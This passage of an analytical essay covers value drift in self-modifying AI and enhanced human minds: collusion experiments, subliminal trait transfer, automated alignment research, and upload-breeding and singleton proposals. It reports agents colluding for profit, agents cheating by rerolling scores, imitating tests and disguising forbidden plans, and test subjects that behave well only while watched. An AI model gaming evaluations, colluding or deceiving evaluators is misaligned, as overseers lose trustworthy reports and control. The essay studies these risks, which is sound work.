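Their other experiment comes closer to testing values. Eight agents each chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's money grew by 20%; otherwise, each colluder lost 20%. Agents who didn't collude kept what they had. When four colluders were enough, training against collusion first reduced the collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate then climbed over three rounds as agents saw collusion succeed. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged collusion.

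An agent that cares only about its expected earnings should collude whenever it thinks success is more likely than not. The agents could judge how likely that was from the record of past rounds, so their goals may have stayed the same while their beliefs about one another changed. The result suggests that training had made them only weakly reluctant to collude, and that profit could overcome this reluctance. Alexander's Gandhi had a similar problem, though his reluctance itself was weakening.

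### Traits that pass from one model to another

A model that trains a successor might pass on more than it or anyone else intends. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an example they called subliminal learning. They told a model to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output and trained another model on them. When they asked the new model for its favourite animal, it often said cats.

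This looks more like a change in values than anything in the experiments above does, and it would be hard to catch by inspecting the data. People ran the training here, but the same change could happen if an AI wrote the training data for its own successor.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in some openly available models but found it fragile. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a training method that needs little computing power because it leaves a network's original settings alone and learns a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" measures how complex it can be. The researchers trained the model Qwen on numbers generated by a version of Qwen that favored wolves, then checked how often the trained model mentioned wolves. It did so 8.9% of the time before the training, 1% after training at rank 2, about 50% at rank 32,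 and about 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole network.

The model's preference for wolves also depended on the instruction at the start of the conversation. In one test, the training examples began by telling the model that it was ChatGPT. It later mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time when a conversation began the same way, but only 0.9% of the time when the instruction said it was Qwen. A value in the sense used here should not vanish when someone changes the model's name, so this preference does not seem to qualify. That is only partly reassuring, because a safety test that used the wrong instruction would have missed the preference.

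The paper's title is slightly overstated. Cloud and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains them for customers. Nief and colleagues could therefore study only open models, and they concentrated on favourite animals. They also cite emergent misalignment, a related finding that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly far beyond that task. People chose that training data too, but the finding makes it more plausible that a narrow change could alter a network's character.

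### Using AI to repair AI

The same tools can also make AI systems safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain other models to remove ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, seeking power, making things up and obeying disguised harmful requests.

For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, another copy of Claude checked the code for rule-breaking, and a small model then trained with the method for about half an hour. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and most of their methods used the small model's own outputs. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests and rejected methods that significantly damaged its mathematics, general knowledge or ability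 to follow instructions.

Each method was scored on what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed on each test. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which makes it hard to score well by exploiting a single measure. A method that closed 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 33%, compared with an ordinary average of 47%, and a method that failed to improve on one test would score zero. In a separate check, methods that the agents had tuned on only one test did not generalise.

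For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further checks generally reduced the bad behaviour in long conversations designed to provoke it, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They altered the networks themselves and improved behaviour on several independent measures. It is harder to tell whether they changed what the models value, since a model could learn to behave well without its values changing.

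Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems, giving each up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on every problem, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

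Another experiment came closer to an AI improving its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a behavioural audit, against 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet used the same audit to guide its search, so the score probably overstates how well that version behaves.

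Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Claude Opus 4.8 also confirmed the suspected cases, so the figure may leave out cheating that the model can't detect or wouldn't classify as cheating.

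Chen and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI can align AI in general. Their tests only approximate how models behave in use, and the team did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their agents could also work only on problems that people already knew how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about problems that nobody yet knows how to measure. Much safety research requires judgements that are hard to check, and automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. Developers would then be confident that a successor was safe when it was not.

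### How close these systems are to the argument

The argument about self-modification depends on a mind becoming far more capable while its values change. None of the experiments here produced both changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* improved the most, but they kept the same network throughout. In the self-training studies, networks did change themselves, but they were fairly limited models following procedures that people had designed, and the main thing they lost was caution.

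The gains in ability were also limited. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and its best agent still fell short of the best commercial systems of the time. A better program can get more out of a network, but only up to a point. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. Their agents got better at producing better agents, but nobody has shown that each round makes the next one easier for long enough to matter.

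These experiments may also date quickly. The original Darwin Gödel Machine used a network from 2024, and a stronger one might find better changes or better ways to defeat a test. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a later system rewrite the script that trains its own network. The researchers could find the missing labels by reading the program. If a similar edit changed the training, its effects would be spread across the network's numerical settings, which nobody can read the way they read a program.

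## How human minds might be enhanced, and with what precautions

A brain's connections are no easier to interpret than a neural network's parameters, so anyone who wants to make people more intelligent must do so without knowing how the brain produces intelligence. One option is to copy gene variants that already occur in people. People differ in intelligence partly because of their genes, and researchers can learn which variants are associated with high test scores without knowing what those variants do in the brain. The other option is to try changes and keep the ones that work, which would be much easier with an upload than with a living person.

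### Embryos, drugs, implants and uploads

tsvibt, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, compares the main routes. tsvibt is a blogger who works on human enhancement, and he wants to see many people seven standard deviations above average in ability. On an IQ scale that is about 205, a level that the usual bell curve gives to roughly one person in a trillion. Only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so there has probably never been such a person.

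| Route | Claimed gain in IQ | Earliest benefit | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryos with chosen genes | 50 points or more | When the child grows up | No |
| Gene editing in adult brains | 30 to 45 points at most | Some time after treatment | Probably not |
| Drugs | Small today, unknown for new kinds | Days to months | Mostly |
| Implants | Small today, unknown for larger ones | After surgery and practice | Partly |
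| Edited uploads | No obvious ceiling | Possibly days | Yes, with a backup |

The gains are guesses by tsvibt, who calls the figures in his summary table "made-up numbers", and nobody has tested the large gains. The other two columns follow from how each route works.

The 50 points for embryos come from a short calculation. A genetic score adds up the small effects of many gene variants, and the best scores explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ. tsvibt rounds this down to a ninth. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, which is a third. If a laboratory could raise an embryo's score by ten standard deviations, then at 15 IQ points per standard deviation the expected gain would be

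10 × 1/3 × 15 = 50 points

Choosing among ordinary embryos achieves much less. The best of ten embryos from the same parents will typically score about 1.1 standard deviations above their average, or about five points by the same calculation. To get the larger gain, a laboratory would have to make a cell with the chosen variants, by editing or by several rounds of selection, and then put the cell's genes into the state that lets an embryo develop normally. Nobody knows how to do the last step reliably, and tsvibt considers it the main bottleneck. The calculation also assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond the range in which researchers measured them. Even if they do, 50 points would take an average child to 150, far short of 205.

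Enhancing an embryo is closer to making a successor than to self-modification, because an embryo has no values yet. The child can't consent to the enhancement, but it doesn't cause value drift, since there was no earlier self to disapprove of the result. The main question is whether enhanced children would grow up to care about the things other people care about. They probably would, at least with modest changes, because the chosen genetic variants already exist in ordinary people.

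Editing the genes in an adult's brain would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. tsvibt expects less from it because many of the relevant genes act in childhood, and editing tools miss many cells and damage some DNA. The treatment could also change the adult's existing values.

He dismisses today's "smart drugs" as "weaksauce". A more ambitious idea is to find the few chemical signals that switch on large groups of genes, as hormones do, and use them to give an adult a child's capacity for learning. Nobody knows whether this would work. Stopping the drug would end its direct effect, but whatever the brain had learned or rewired in the meantime would remain.

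Current implants make fewer than 10,000 connections with the brain, and tsvibt thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. The electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, so switching an implant off would not restore the brain. Linking two people's brains might need only a hundredth as many connections, though the pair might not be much better at hard problems than two people talking to each other. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that a screen already delivers information to the brain quite well. A better device would have to deliver skills or understanding, and nobody knows how the brain stores those.

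An upload, if one existed, would be the easiest human mind to change, because engineers could edit, copy and restore it like other software. But tsvibt thinks uploading is more likely to cause value drift than any other route to enhancement. Developers would probably fill gaps in an emulation with whatever made it work. The structures beneath the cortex, which matter especially for motivation, are more varied than the cortex and would be harder to model. An upload could therefore have altered values before anyone tried to enhance it.

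### Enhancing people before building AI

Many people who want cleverer humans hope that such humans would work out how to build a Friendly AI before somebody builds an unfriendly one. In 2011 a LessWrong contributor argued that humans seem barely intelligent enough to build any superintelligence. Building a friendly one must be at least as hard, because it also needs the right goals, and it would be surprising if both required exactly the same level of intelligence. The contributor suggested using cloning or embryo selection to raise a generation of people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, while trying to delay AI until they grew up. If the effort went wrong, human values would at least have some influence on what followed.

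One reader replied that knowledge accumulates, so a species can eventually build things that were once far beyond it. Humans invented windmills and later space shuttles without becoming cleverer. The contributor doubted that this holds at every level, since a species just clever enough for windmills might never master the mathematics that a shuttle needs. Yudkowsky had raised a different problem in his 2008 chapter. He compared enhancing a brain to inflating a bird to the size of a 747. If building an AI from scratch is easier, as building the airliner would be, people who wait for enhanced humans will be too late.

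A 2013 review on the same forum was less enthusiastic. The reviewer thought that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could design a Friendly AI within 50 to 150 years, provided they worked on the right problems and nobody was racing them to build an unfriendly one, which is easier. If they failed, it would probably be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and the reviewer wasn't confident that either improves much with IQ above about 140. Enhancement would also speed up all of science, including AI research, and the reviewer leaned towards thinking that slower progress would be safer. Safety researchers might keep an enhancement to themselves if it had a drawback few others would accept, such as a 10% risk of cancer, but the reviewer thought it would otherwise be very hard to keep secret.

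Another participant thought the review addressed the wrong question. Ordinary researchers might well design a Friendly AI, but they might also wrongly think they had succeeded. A smarter team would be worth having if it made that mistake less often.

tsvibt has since set out the arguments on both sides. tsvibt, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, begins with a version of what philosophers call the reversal test. (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification.) Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so raising it would probably help. But in a sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he gives a reason why the present level might be special. Laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change could leave society less able to restrain dangerous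 research.

He also argues that a good outcome needs more new ideas than a bad one, just as surgery takes more knowledge than injuring someone with a knife. If developers have only one chance to get a superintelligence right, they can't learn by trial and error, so extra intelligence should help the careful side most.

The sequel, however, gives reasons to expect that many moderately enhanced people would speed up AI development more than safety research. Researchers who make AI more capable can run an experiment, see at once whether it worked and combine the result with other people's ideas. Safety researchers can't yet experiment on the minds that worry them most, and they have fewer problems that many people can work on at once, so their progress depends more on a few exceptional people. Persuading governments to regulate AI takes time and patience, and greater intelligence does little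 to speed it up.

Who gets the enhancement therefore matters. A small, carefully chosen team might favour safety, but tsvibt assumes that everyone will have access, because he considers restrictions mostly impractical and unfair. So his case for enhancement has to rely more on its general benefits, such as medical progress that gives people less reason to gamble on AI.

Enhancement may also leave people more able but no wiser. tsvibt compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. As evidence, a reader of the sequel noted that millions of people have IQs above 145 (estimates in the discussion ran from one million to eleven million), but almost none work on the risks from AI. This suggests that high intelligence doesn't reliably lead people to the problem. However, some of them may have considered the risk and disagreed about it, and the plan needs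 only a few people to work on the problem.

Time may be the most serious difficulty. One participant in the same discussion thought that strong genetic enhancement might be technically possible within five to ten years, given $200 million to $1 billion in funding. The children would need about twenty years to grow up, so they would start work 25 to 30 years from now. Another participant guessed that even a gain of 20 to 30 points would take about fifty years. If AI passes human ability in the next decade, enhancement would come too late on either schedule unless someone delays AI.

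### Yudkowsky's earlier warnings and present support

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies must shut down first, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades and couldn't win a race against them. They hope for people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann, who might notice when they were fooling themselves and stop expecting ideas to work when they won't.

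This seems to reverse Yudkowsky's earlier position. In 2001 he wanted a Friendly AI to come before any superintelligent upload. In "Growing Up is Hard" he warned that people who upgraded their own brains would have to become smart enough to do it safely before they went mad, and that if they failed, insane and very powerful minds might end up in charge of everyone else.

The two positions are more compatible than they seem. The earlier warnings were mainly about people who keep changing themselves until they are far beyond human. Yudkowsky and Soares now want to enhance people modestly, stop, and have the enhanced people design an AI to do the rest. They expect these people to have essentially the same emotions and brain architecture as everyone else. Their view of the alternative seems to have changed most. They now think humans are nowhere close to making a superintelligence safe, so a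 risky enhancement can look better than it did, even if it is no safer.

A person much more intelligent than von Neumann would still be outside the range that evolution has tested, even if every gene involved is an ordinary one. Yudkowsky and Soares set three conditions for avoiding trouble: the people should be visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence should rise slowly, and they should work in a well-designed institution. They concede that a power grab is a reasonable fear. Visible altruism is a weak safeguard, because the manipulative people Althaus and Baumann describe could be good at appearing altruistic.

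### Breeding cleverer uploads

Uploads would allow a faster and riskier kind of enhancement. In 2016, a forum writer proposed breeding them with an evolutionary algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection.

1. Make many copies of an upload and change each copy's simulated brain in a different way.
2. Give the copies difficult problems and enough time to work on them.
3. Keep the copies that do best and discard or store the rest.
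4. Copy and change the winners, then repeat.

The search is practical because nobody has to understand why a change works, but that is also why values might drift. If being slightly more ruthless helps a copy score slightly higher, the search will tend to favour ruthlessness in every generation. These changes would add up, whereas random ones would partly cancel out.

The writer hoped that, before too much drift had occurred, one of the improved minds would learn how to enhance itself without drifting further. Another possibility was to stop enhancing the uploads once they were somewhat cleverer than any human and have them design a Friendly AI instead.

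The search could be very quick. A month contains 43,200 minutes, so a one-month trial at 1,000 times normal speed takes about 43 minutes of clock time. If making and scoring the copies takes no extra time, 100 generations take three days. A supervisor who left on Friday evening and returned on Monday morning would miss more than 80 generations. The search would need enormous computing power, since running 1,000 copies at that speed takes as much computing as running a million uploads at normal speed.

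The same search lasts more than eight years in subjective time. Unmodified uploads running at 1,000 times normal speed could follow it about as easily as people follow an ordinary research project. The 2016 writer counted this as an advantage over AI, because an AI might improve in ways that don't depend on giving a human-like brain a month to solve problems.

### Whether random changes could help a brain

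Robin Hanson doubts that this would work. In *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of uploads, he expects people to be able to run a brain on a computer long before they understand it well enough to improve it. Brains are complicated and fragile, so a change made without understanding will nearly always do harm.

The 2016 writer replied that brains are surprisingly tough. Some people function well after surgeons remove an entire hemisphere, and some evidence suggests that electrical stimulation can improve performance on narrow tasks. The writer also discussed this with Hanson, who seemed to think someone might use such a search to make uploads much more intelligent, but doubted that this would greatly change their society.

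A brain that survives damage isn't necessarily easy to improve, so the hemisphere cases don't directly answer Hanson. But a search can succeed even if nearly every change is harmful. Suppose one random change in 1,000 is an improvement. A generation of 10,000 copies, each with one change, would then contain about ten improved minds, and one is enough. But if an improvement requires three changes that are useless or harmful on their own, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring, only about one copy in a billion will have all three. Nobody knows which case is closer to how brains work. Brains may also allow many small improvements that lead nowhere, so a search might have to keep some worse versions to reach better ones, as with the coding agents, where some ancestors of the best agents scored lower than their own parents.

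People might be able to improve uploads this way without understanding intelligence well enough to build an AI from scratch, just as farmers bred better cattle for centuries without understanding genes. Another critic thought this unlikely. However, the brain scans and neuron models that an upload requires might help AI researchers, so AI could still arrive first.

### Volunteers and damaged copies

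Even a successful search would produce many damaged minds. With 1,000 copies in each generation, 100 generations would create 100,000 copies. If each lived for a month, together they would have more than 8,000 years of experience. Some might be in pain, terrified or unable to understand what had happened to them. A person who agreed to the experiment before the upload was copied might not be able to consent on behalf of copies that had changed since. Deleting a copy would end its suffering but might also end the life of someone who wants to go on living, and storing it would postpone the decision.

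Embryo selection would avoid most of this, since it works with gene variants that already produce healthy people. But it is far too slow to repeat for 100 generations.

The 2016 writer expected the first uploading methods to destroy the original brain and to be quite likely to fail, so they would attract people with a high tolerance for risk. Among those people, only the ones who weren't horrified by the need to create damaged copies would go on to run a search on themselves. The project would therefore tend to exclude people who took caution and stable goals seriously.

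The writer hoped uploading would attract cautious volunteers, because people who like the idea are often worried about AI. A reader pointed out that although people who worry about AI tend to like uploading, the average uploading enthusiast may never have thought about AI risk. The same reader suggested starting with the preserved brains of people who had died, and first reviving those who had cared about the problem. They would need to give permission while alive, and nobody could later explain what the search involved and ask them again.

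*HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that other methods could introduce a similar bias. If most countries discourage enhancement, the people and governments who use it anyway may tend to be those who ignore warnings. Parents who choose it for their children may be unusually confident in technology and may raise the children to share that confidence. These children could be more reckless than average even if their brains were otherwise ordinary.

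The 2016 writer thought a monopoly or strict regulation would be safer than letting everyone use the technology, because a single organisation in control of it could turn away reckless volunteers. But everything would then depend on that organisation. People who fear accidents will usually prefer such control, but those who fear tyrants will worry about giving anyone a monopoly on cleverer minds.

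### Precautions and how they fail

Most of the proposed precautions are ordinary good practice in medicine and engineering. Each would probably reduce the risk but also fails in its own way.

Small steps limit the damage from any one mistake and make its cause easier to find, but they also make the damage harder to notice. As with the statistical Gödel machine, a small change takes far more testing to confirm than a large one. Ten small losses of kindness could therefore go unnoticed, even if testing would have caught one large loss.

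Competition puts pressure on people who enhance themselves slowly. *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) describes an "enhanced rat race" in which each group of enhanced people risks losing out to the next, because the technology keeps improving. Someone who had a small enhancement last year would then have a reason to get a larger one this year, before the effects of the first were clear.

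An upload, unlike a person with a living brain, can be restored from a backup made before a change. This helps only if someone notices the problem and is able to restore the backup. The changed upload may object, because restoration would erase everything it has experienced since the backup was made, and by its new values nothing is wrong. If the fault appeared several changes earlier, recent backups will contain it too.

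An engineer can also test a change on a copy of a mind and leave the original alone. This can reveal obvious problems, such as psychosis or memory loss, before anyone else makes the same change. But a copy that has become more selfish and remembers the purpose of the test has a reason to behave well until the test ends. Some changes may also matter only once a mind has power, which nobody would want to give an untested copy.

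Long gaps between generations leave time for slow-acting faults to appear. The 2016 writer also wanted the improved minds to use that time to redesign the search so that later generations would drift less. That works if their values are still sound, but minds that had already drifted would design the search to preserve their drifted values. A project that waits can also lose to one that doesn't, so everyone able to run a search would have to agree to the delay.

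Stopping early avoids the riskiest steps, since each change takes the brain further from anything evolution has tested. But it is hard to know when to stop. If the uploads are not yet clever enough to design a Friendly AI, their creators will be tempted to try one more generation. The uploads may also want to continue, and they will be better at arguing than their creators. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan depends on this precaution, because it relies on researchers who stop at a modest level of enhancement.

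Unenhanced outside judges can compare each new mind with the person it came from. Their values don't change with the subject's, which makes them a better check than the subject's own opinion. However, they may understand less of what the mind says and does as it becomes more capable. A dishonest mind could persuade them that a change in its values was a discovery they were too slow to follow. If the judges enhance themselves to keep up, their own values might change too.

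### Keeping AI level with people

Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, proposes tying human enhancement to the progress of AI. He argues that any mind far more intelligent than those around it is dangerous, whatever its designers intended. He would therefore have an AI improve itself in stages, so that nobody becomes superintelligent compared with anyone else. Before each stage, the AI would have to find a way to raise humans to the level it was about to reach, and test whether that had worked.

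Cortese admits that an AI can change much faster than a person, because it only has to rewrite software, while a person has to find a safe way to alter living tissue. He also worries that a person whose brain changed too quickly might not experience the result as a continuation of the same life. The AI would therefore have to spend most of its time waiting for people to catch up. If it could complete a stage in a day but people needed a year, a rival that didn't wait could complete 365 stages while the waiting AI completed one.

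Cortese thinks his scheme avoids the need for a goal that survives repeated self-modification. But the AI's commitment to wait would have to survive every stage, so the scheme still needs such a goal. People would also have to go through as many risky enhancements as the AI, and a test of equal intelligence wouldn't show whether their values had survived.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea of enhancing humans to keep pace with AI. They compare it to building cyborg horses with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. A horse that matches a racing car may be possible in principle, but nobody would have built one before the car. Even if a person with an implant could control ten computers at once, an AI might control a million and work thousands of times faster. They still support enhancement in *If Anyone Builds It*, as a way to produce better researchers while AI development is halted.

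### Adding up the risk

Several imperfect precautions together may still catch most faults. Suppose that 2% of enhancement steps damage a mind's values, and that the tests catch 90% of those. The chance that a given step does damage that nobody detects is then 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%. That sounds small, but over 100 steps the chance of at least one undetected fault is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

These inputs are invented, since nobody has enhanced minds in this way, but they show how a low risk at each step builds up. Stopping after 20 steps would reduce the chance to about 4%. Tests that caught 99% of the damage would reduce the risk over all 100 steps to about 2%. Some undetected faults would not be disastrous, because they would only change how much a mind cares about one good thing compared with another.

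The calculation optimistically assumes that the tests stay equally good throughout and that every fault shows up during the trial. If each new version judges the next, a missed fault can change the standard that later versions have to meet. A mind that has lost some of its compassion may see nothing wrong with a successor that has lost a little more. Tests by unenhanced judges also get worse if the judges find each version harder to understand than the last. Suppose the tests catch 90% of faults at first, but this share falls by half a percentage point with each step, to about 40% by the hundredth. The chance of at least one undetected fault then rises from 18% to about 50%.

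Faults that appear late, like the compulsions some patients developed after years on dopamine agonists, have a similar effect. If half of the damaging changes show no sign until the trial is over, tests that catch 90% of the rest catch only 45% of the total. The chance of an undetected fault at each step becomes 1.1%, and the chance of at least one over 100 steps is about 67%.

Longer trials would catch more of these faults. For an upload running at 1,000 times normal speed, a five-year trial takes less than two days of real time. But 100 such trials in a row would extend the search from three days to six months, and a team with a rival might decide that a month of testing was enough.

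## Running a civilisation of uploads before anyone is enhanced

Most precautions against a bad enhancement take time, and a team with rivals has little to spare. One proposal would gain time by having researchers copy a group of people as uploads, without trying to improve them, and run the uploads fast. The uploads would spend a very long subjective time working out what people value and how a mind could change itself without losing those values, and nobody would edit a mind until they had the answers.

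The standard calculation comes from Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Salamon recalled that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a team had the same lead in uploading, and its uploads ran at 1,000 times normal speed, they would have

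4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years

of subjective time before a rival caught up. The whole history of mathematical proof, from the ancient Greeks to the present, takes up only about 2,600 years. But the result depends as much on the speed as on the lead. A lead of four months at the same speed gives about 333 years, and a lead of four years at five times normal speed gives just 20.

### Taking control before changing anyone

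Shulman made a more ambitious version of the argument in the 2010 LessWrong debate about uploads and Friendly AI. Nesov expected the values of edited uploads to drift, but granted that unedited ones might help as faster researchers. He thought these unedited uploads could speed up dangerous AI just as easily, so somebody would have to manage them closely, which might be nearly impossible once the technology spread.

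Shulman replied that uploads might make it possible to create a singleton, a single decision-maker able to prevent threats to its control of the world. The singleton could hold back AI development everywhere and then take billions of subjective years to design a safe AI. He thought this might be the most likely route to a good outcome if safe AI is much harder to build than other AI, or if learning to build one kind requires learning to build the other. Nesov agreed, provided the singleton could ban other uses of uploading.

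A single upload running at 1,000 times normal speed would need a million years of clock time to live through a billion years. A million such uploads would live through a billion person-years in one clock year, though much of their work would have to happen in parallel. A singleton can take as long as it likes because it has no rivals, so the original team's lead only has to last until the team has secured control.

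In 2011 Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, listed ways in which humanity or its values might survive the arrival of superintelligence. If uploads came first, one might make itself superintelligent and then take over the world. Alternatively, a group of uploads might take over first and then take their time modifying themselves or building a Friendly AI. He later added that such a group might never modify itself. In a third scenario, uploads would compete with one another and nobody would be in charge. The proposal to wait before enhancing anyone fits best with the second scenario, which is uncomfortable because a cautious plan would then begin with a takeover.

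In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin considers a smaller version that copies only one person, someone with long training in moral philosophy and AI safety. The copies would watch the world's computers and stop anyone from building a superintelligence. The candidate would have to be comfortable with having many copies and with others often restarting them. The problems Turchin lists include corruption by power, mental illness in a mind without a body or friends, and the possibility that the upload would feel like a slave.

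The full proposal needs several things at once:

- faithful copies, since an upload that thinks strangely may also value strange things
- a lead over anyone who would use uploads or AI less carefully
- a ban on editing minds and on building unsafe AI, with some means of enforcing it
- a society of uploads that stays sane, and true to what its members valued on reflection, for as long as the work takes.

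Salamon described uploads as an unstable state that would eventually give way to something more lasting, such as totalitarianism, extinction, or a controlled or uncontrolled intelligence explosion. She considered the present world unstable in the same way. She claimed that uploads would probably improve the odds of a good outcome, and that the question deserved investigation.

### Defining the answer without living through it

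The AI researcher Paul Christiano has a related idea, a version of "indirect normativity", that uses such a civilisation only to define a goal. Designers would write a precise mathematical description of a person's mind and of an imaginary setting in which that person could think for as long as they wanted, with any help. A powerful AI would aim to do whatever the person would finally recommend.

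Nobody has to run this civilisation, just as people can talk about the trillionth prime number without calculating it. The AI would act on its best estimate of what the civilisation would conclude. It could probably tell without a simulation that people who thought for 1,000 years would still object to torture.

This approach avoids creating uploads who might suffer, and it doesn't need computers fast enough to run them. But an imagined civilisation can go wrong in the same ways as a real one. If the imaginary person would go mad after 500 years, the AI would be trying to follow a mad person's recommendations. And no one would actually be living through those years to notice the problem and stop the process.

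The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill use the term "long reflection" for a period in which humanity, having made itself reasonably safe from catastrophe, works out what it wants from the future before doing anything irreversible. Ordinary people could do this over many generations, thinking at normal speed. Uploads could take part, but the idea doesn't depend on them or on staying ahead of a rival. The uploads-first proposal is partly a plan for reaching that safety, so it has to work while the danger remains.

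### Faster research of every kind

If human researchers can design AGI, uploads of them can design it sooner. Salamon gives this as one reason a world of uploads wouldn't last. Someone in the fast civilisation might build an unfriendly AI in its second subjective century, or a rival's uploads might do so as soon as the lead ran out.

Running uploads faster helps those who want to be cautious. To an upload running at 1,000 times normal speed, every other computer seems 1,000 times slower, so uploads would have much more time to study any AI program they were running. Salamon mentions Yudkowsky's joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. For these uploads, 18 months of improvement in computers would take 1,500 subjective years.

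The same slowness limits safety research. A training run that takes three months of clock time would last 250 subjective years, so in four years the uploads could do only 16 such runs in sequence. They could use the 4,000 subjective years for theory and for experiments on themselves. If making AI safe requires many large experiments, speed would help much less than the calculation suggests.

The uploads are supposed to learn how to edit minds safely, and a ban on editing makes that harder. They could still learn a good deal by recording every simulated neuron in their own brains for years, which nobody can do with a living brain, and by trying changes on emulated mice. But tests on mice wouldn't show whether a change affects human values such as a concern for justice. At some point the researchers would need to change a human mind to test their theory, and they would face the same problems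 with test copies as anyone else, though they would understand much more by then.

### Drift without editing

A society's values can change even under a ban on editing minds, because the mix of people can change. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees because the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. Her copies reason the same way and agree to be copied too. Wages for contract lawyers fall to the lowest level that any capable lawyer will accept, and by then a large share of the profession may be copies of one person.

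Suppose a society begins with 1,000 uploads. Ten of them, and all their copies, are willing to copy themselves once a year, and the other 990 never do. After ten years there are 10,240 of the willing kind, or 91% of the population. If the uploads run at 1,000 times normal speed, this takes less than four calendar days. No individual has changed their mind, but the society now has the values of what used to be 1% of its members.

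Hanson expects this selection to favour people who value life even when it is hard, who will work for very little, and who see losing a copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken party. Investors could speed it up by lending to people with the most extreme and pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay. Children would become rare because training a new person costs far more than copying a trained one.

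Nick Bostrom's essay "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) takes the idea further. As Salamon summarises it, people may learn to produce the skills a job requires without the other traits that have always come with them. Competition could then remove happiness, humour and even consciousness if they didn't make people more competitive. An effective ban on editing would prevent the most extreme version, but not the scenario with Hanson's lawyers, which requires no editing.

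Hanson was describing an open market, but an organisation running a research civilisation could forbid copying or allow every member the same number of copies, which would stop the change in the example. It would have to keep this rule even when more copies of its best researchers would finish the work sooner.

Culture would be harder to control. With no new generations to start afresh, the same minds would keep accumulating experience. Hanson also suspects that members of a very large family of copies would try to differ from each other in values as well as habits. Some of this change would be moral progress that the original people would have welcomed. The civilisation exists partly to produce such progress, so it needs a way to tell progress from drift, but how to do that is one of the questions it was set up to answer.

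### Isolation and old age

No human has lived for even 200 years, so nobody knows what 4,000 years would do to a mind. Hanson suggests that after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, uploads might go mad in some unknown way or gradually lose the ability to learn. They might also go mad or try to kill themselves if they had no connection to the world. He thinks they could cope with fairly crude hands, eyes and ears, and a good virtual world would presumably help.

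At high speed, though, the uploads would in practice have only each other for company. If a biological person took ten seconds to answer a question, an upload running at 1,000 times normal speed would wait almost three hours for the reply. Thousands of uploads with a rich virtual world might cope with this isolation, but it would be a severe test for a dozen.

If minds do wear out, the civilisation could keep each person going for a limited time and then start again from an early backup. Suppose each copy works well for 50 years. Four thousand years would then take 80 copies of each person in succession, and each copy would have to learn what the previous ones had discovered. If this learning took 20 years at first, 30 years would be left for new work, and that time would shrink as knowledge grew. Academics deal with the same problem by specialising, which a small group can't do for long.

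### Superorganisms

Restarting from backups would also limit drift. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a society built on this technique. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related uploads who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Its founders would test one upload, using staged situations and direct inspection of its software, until they were sure of its loyalties, then copy it as often as they needed. Each copy would work for a short period, then consent to be deleted and replaced by a fresh copy before its values had time to change.

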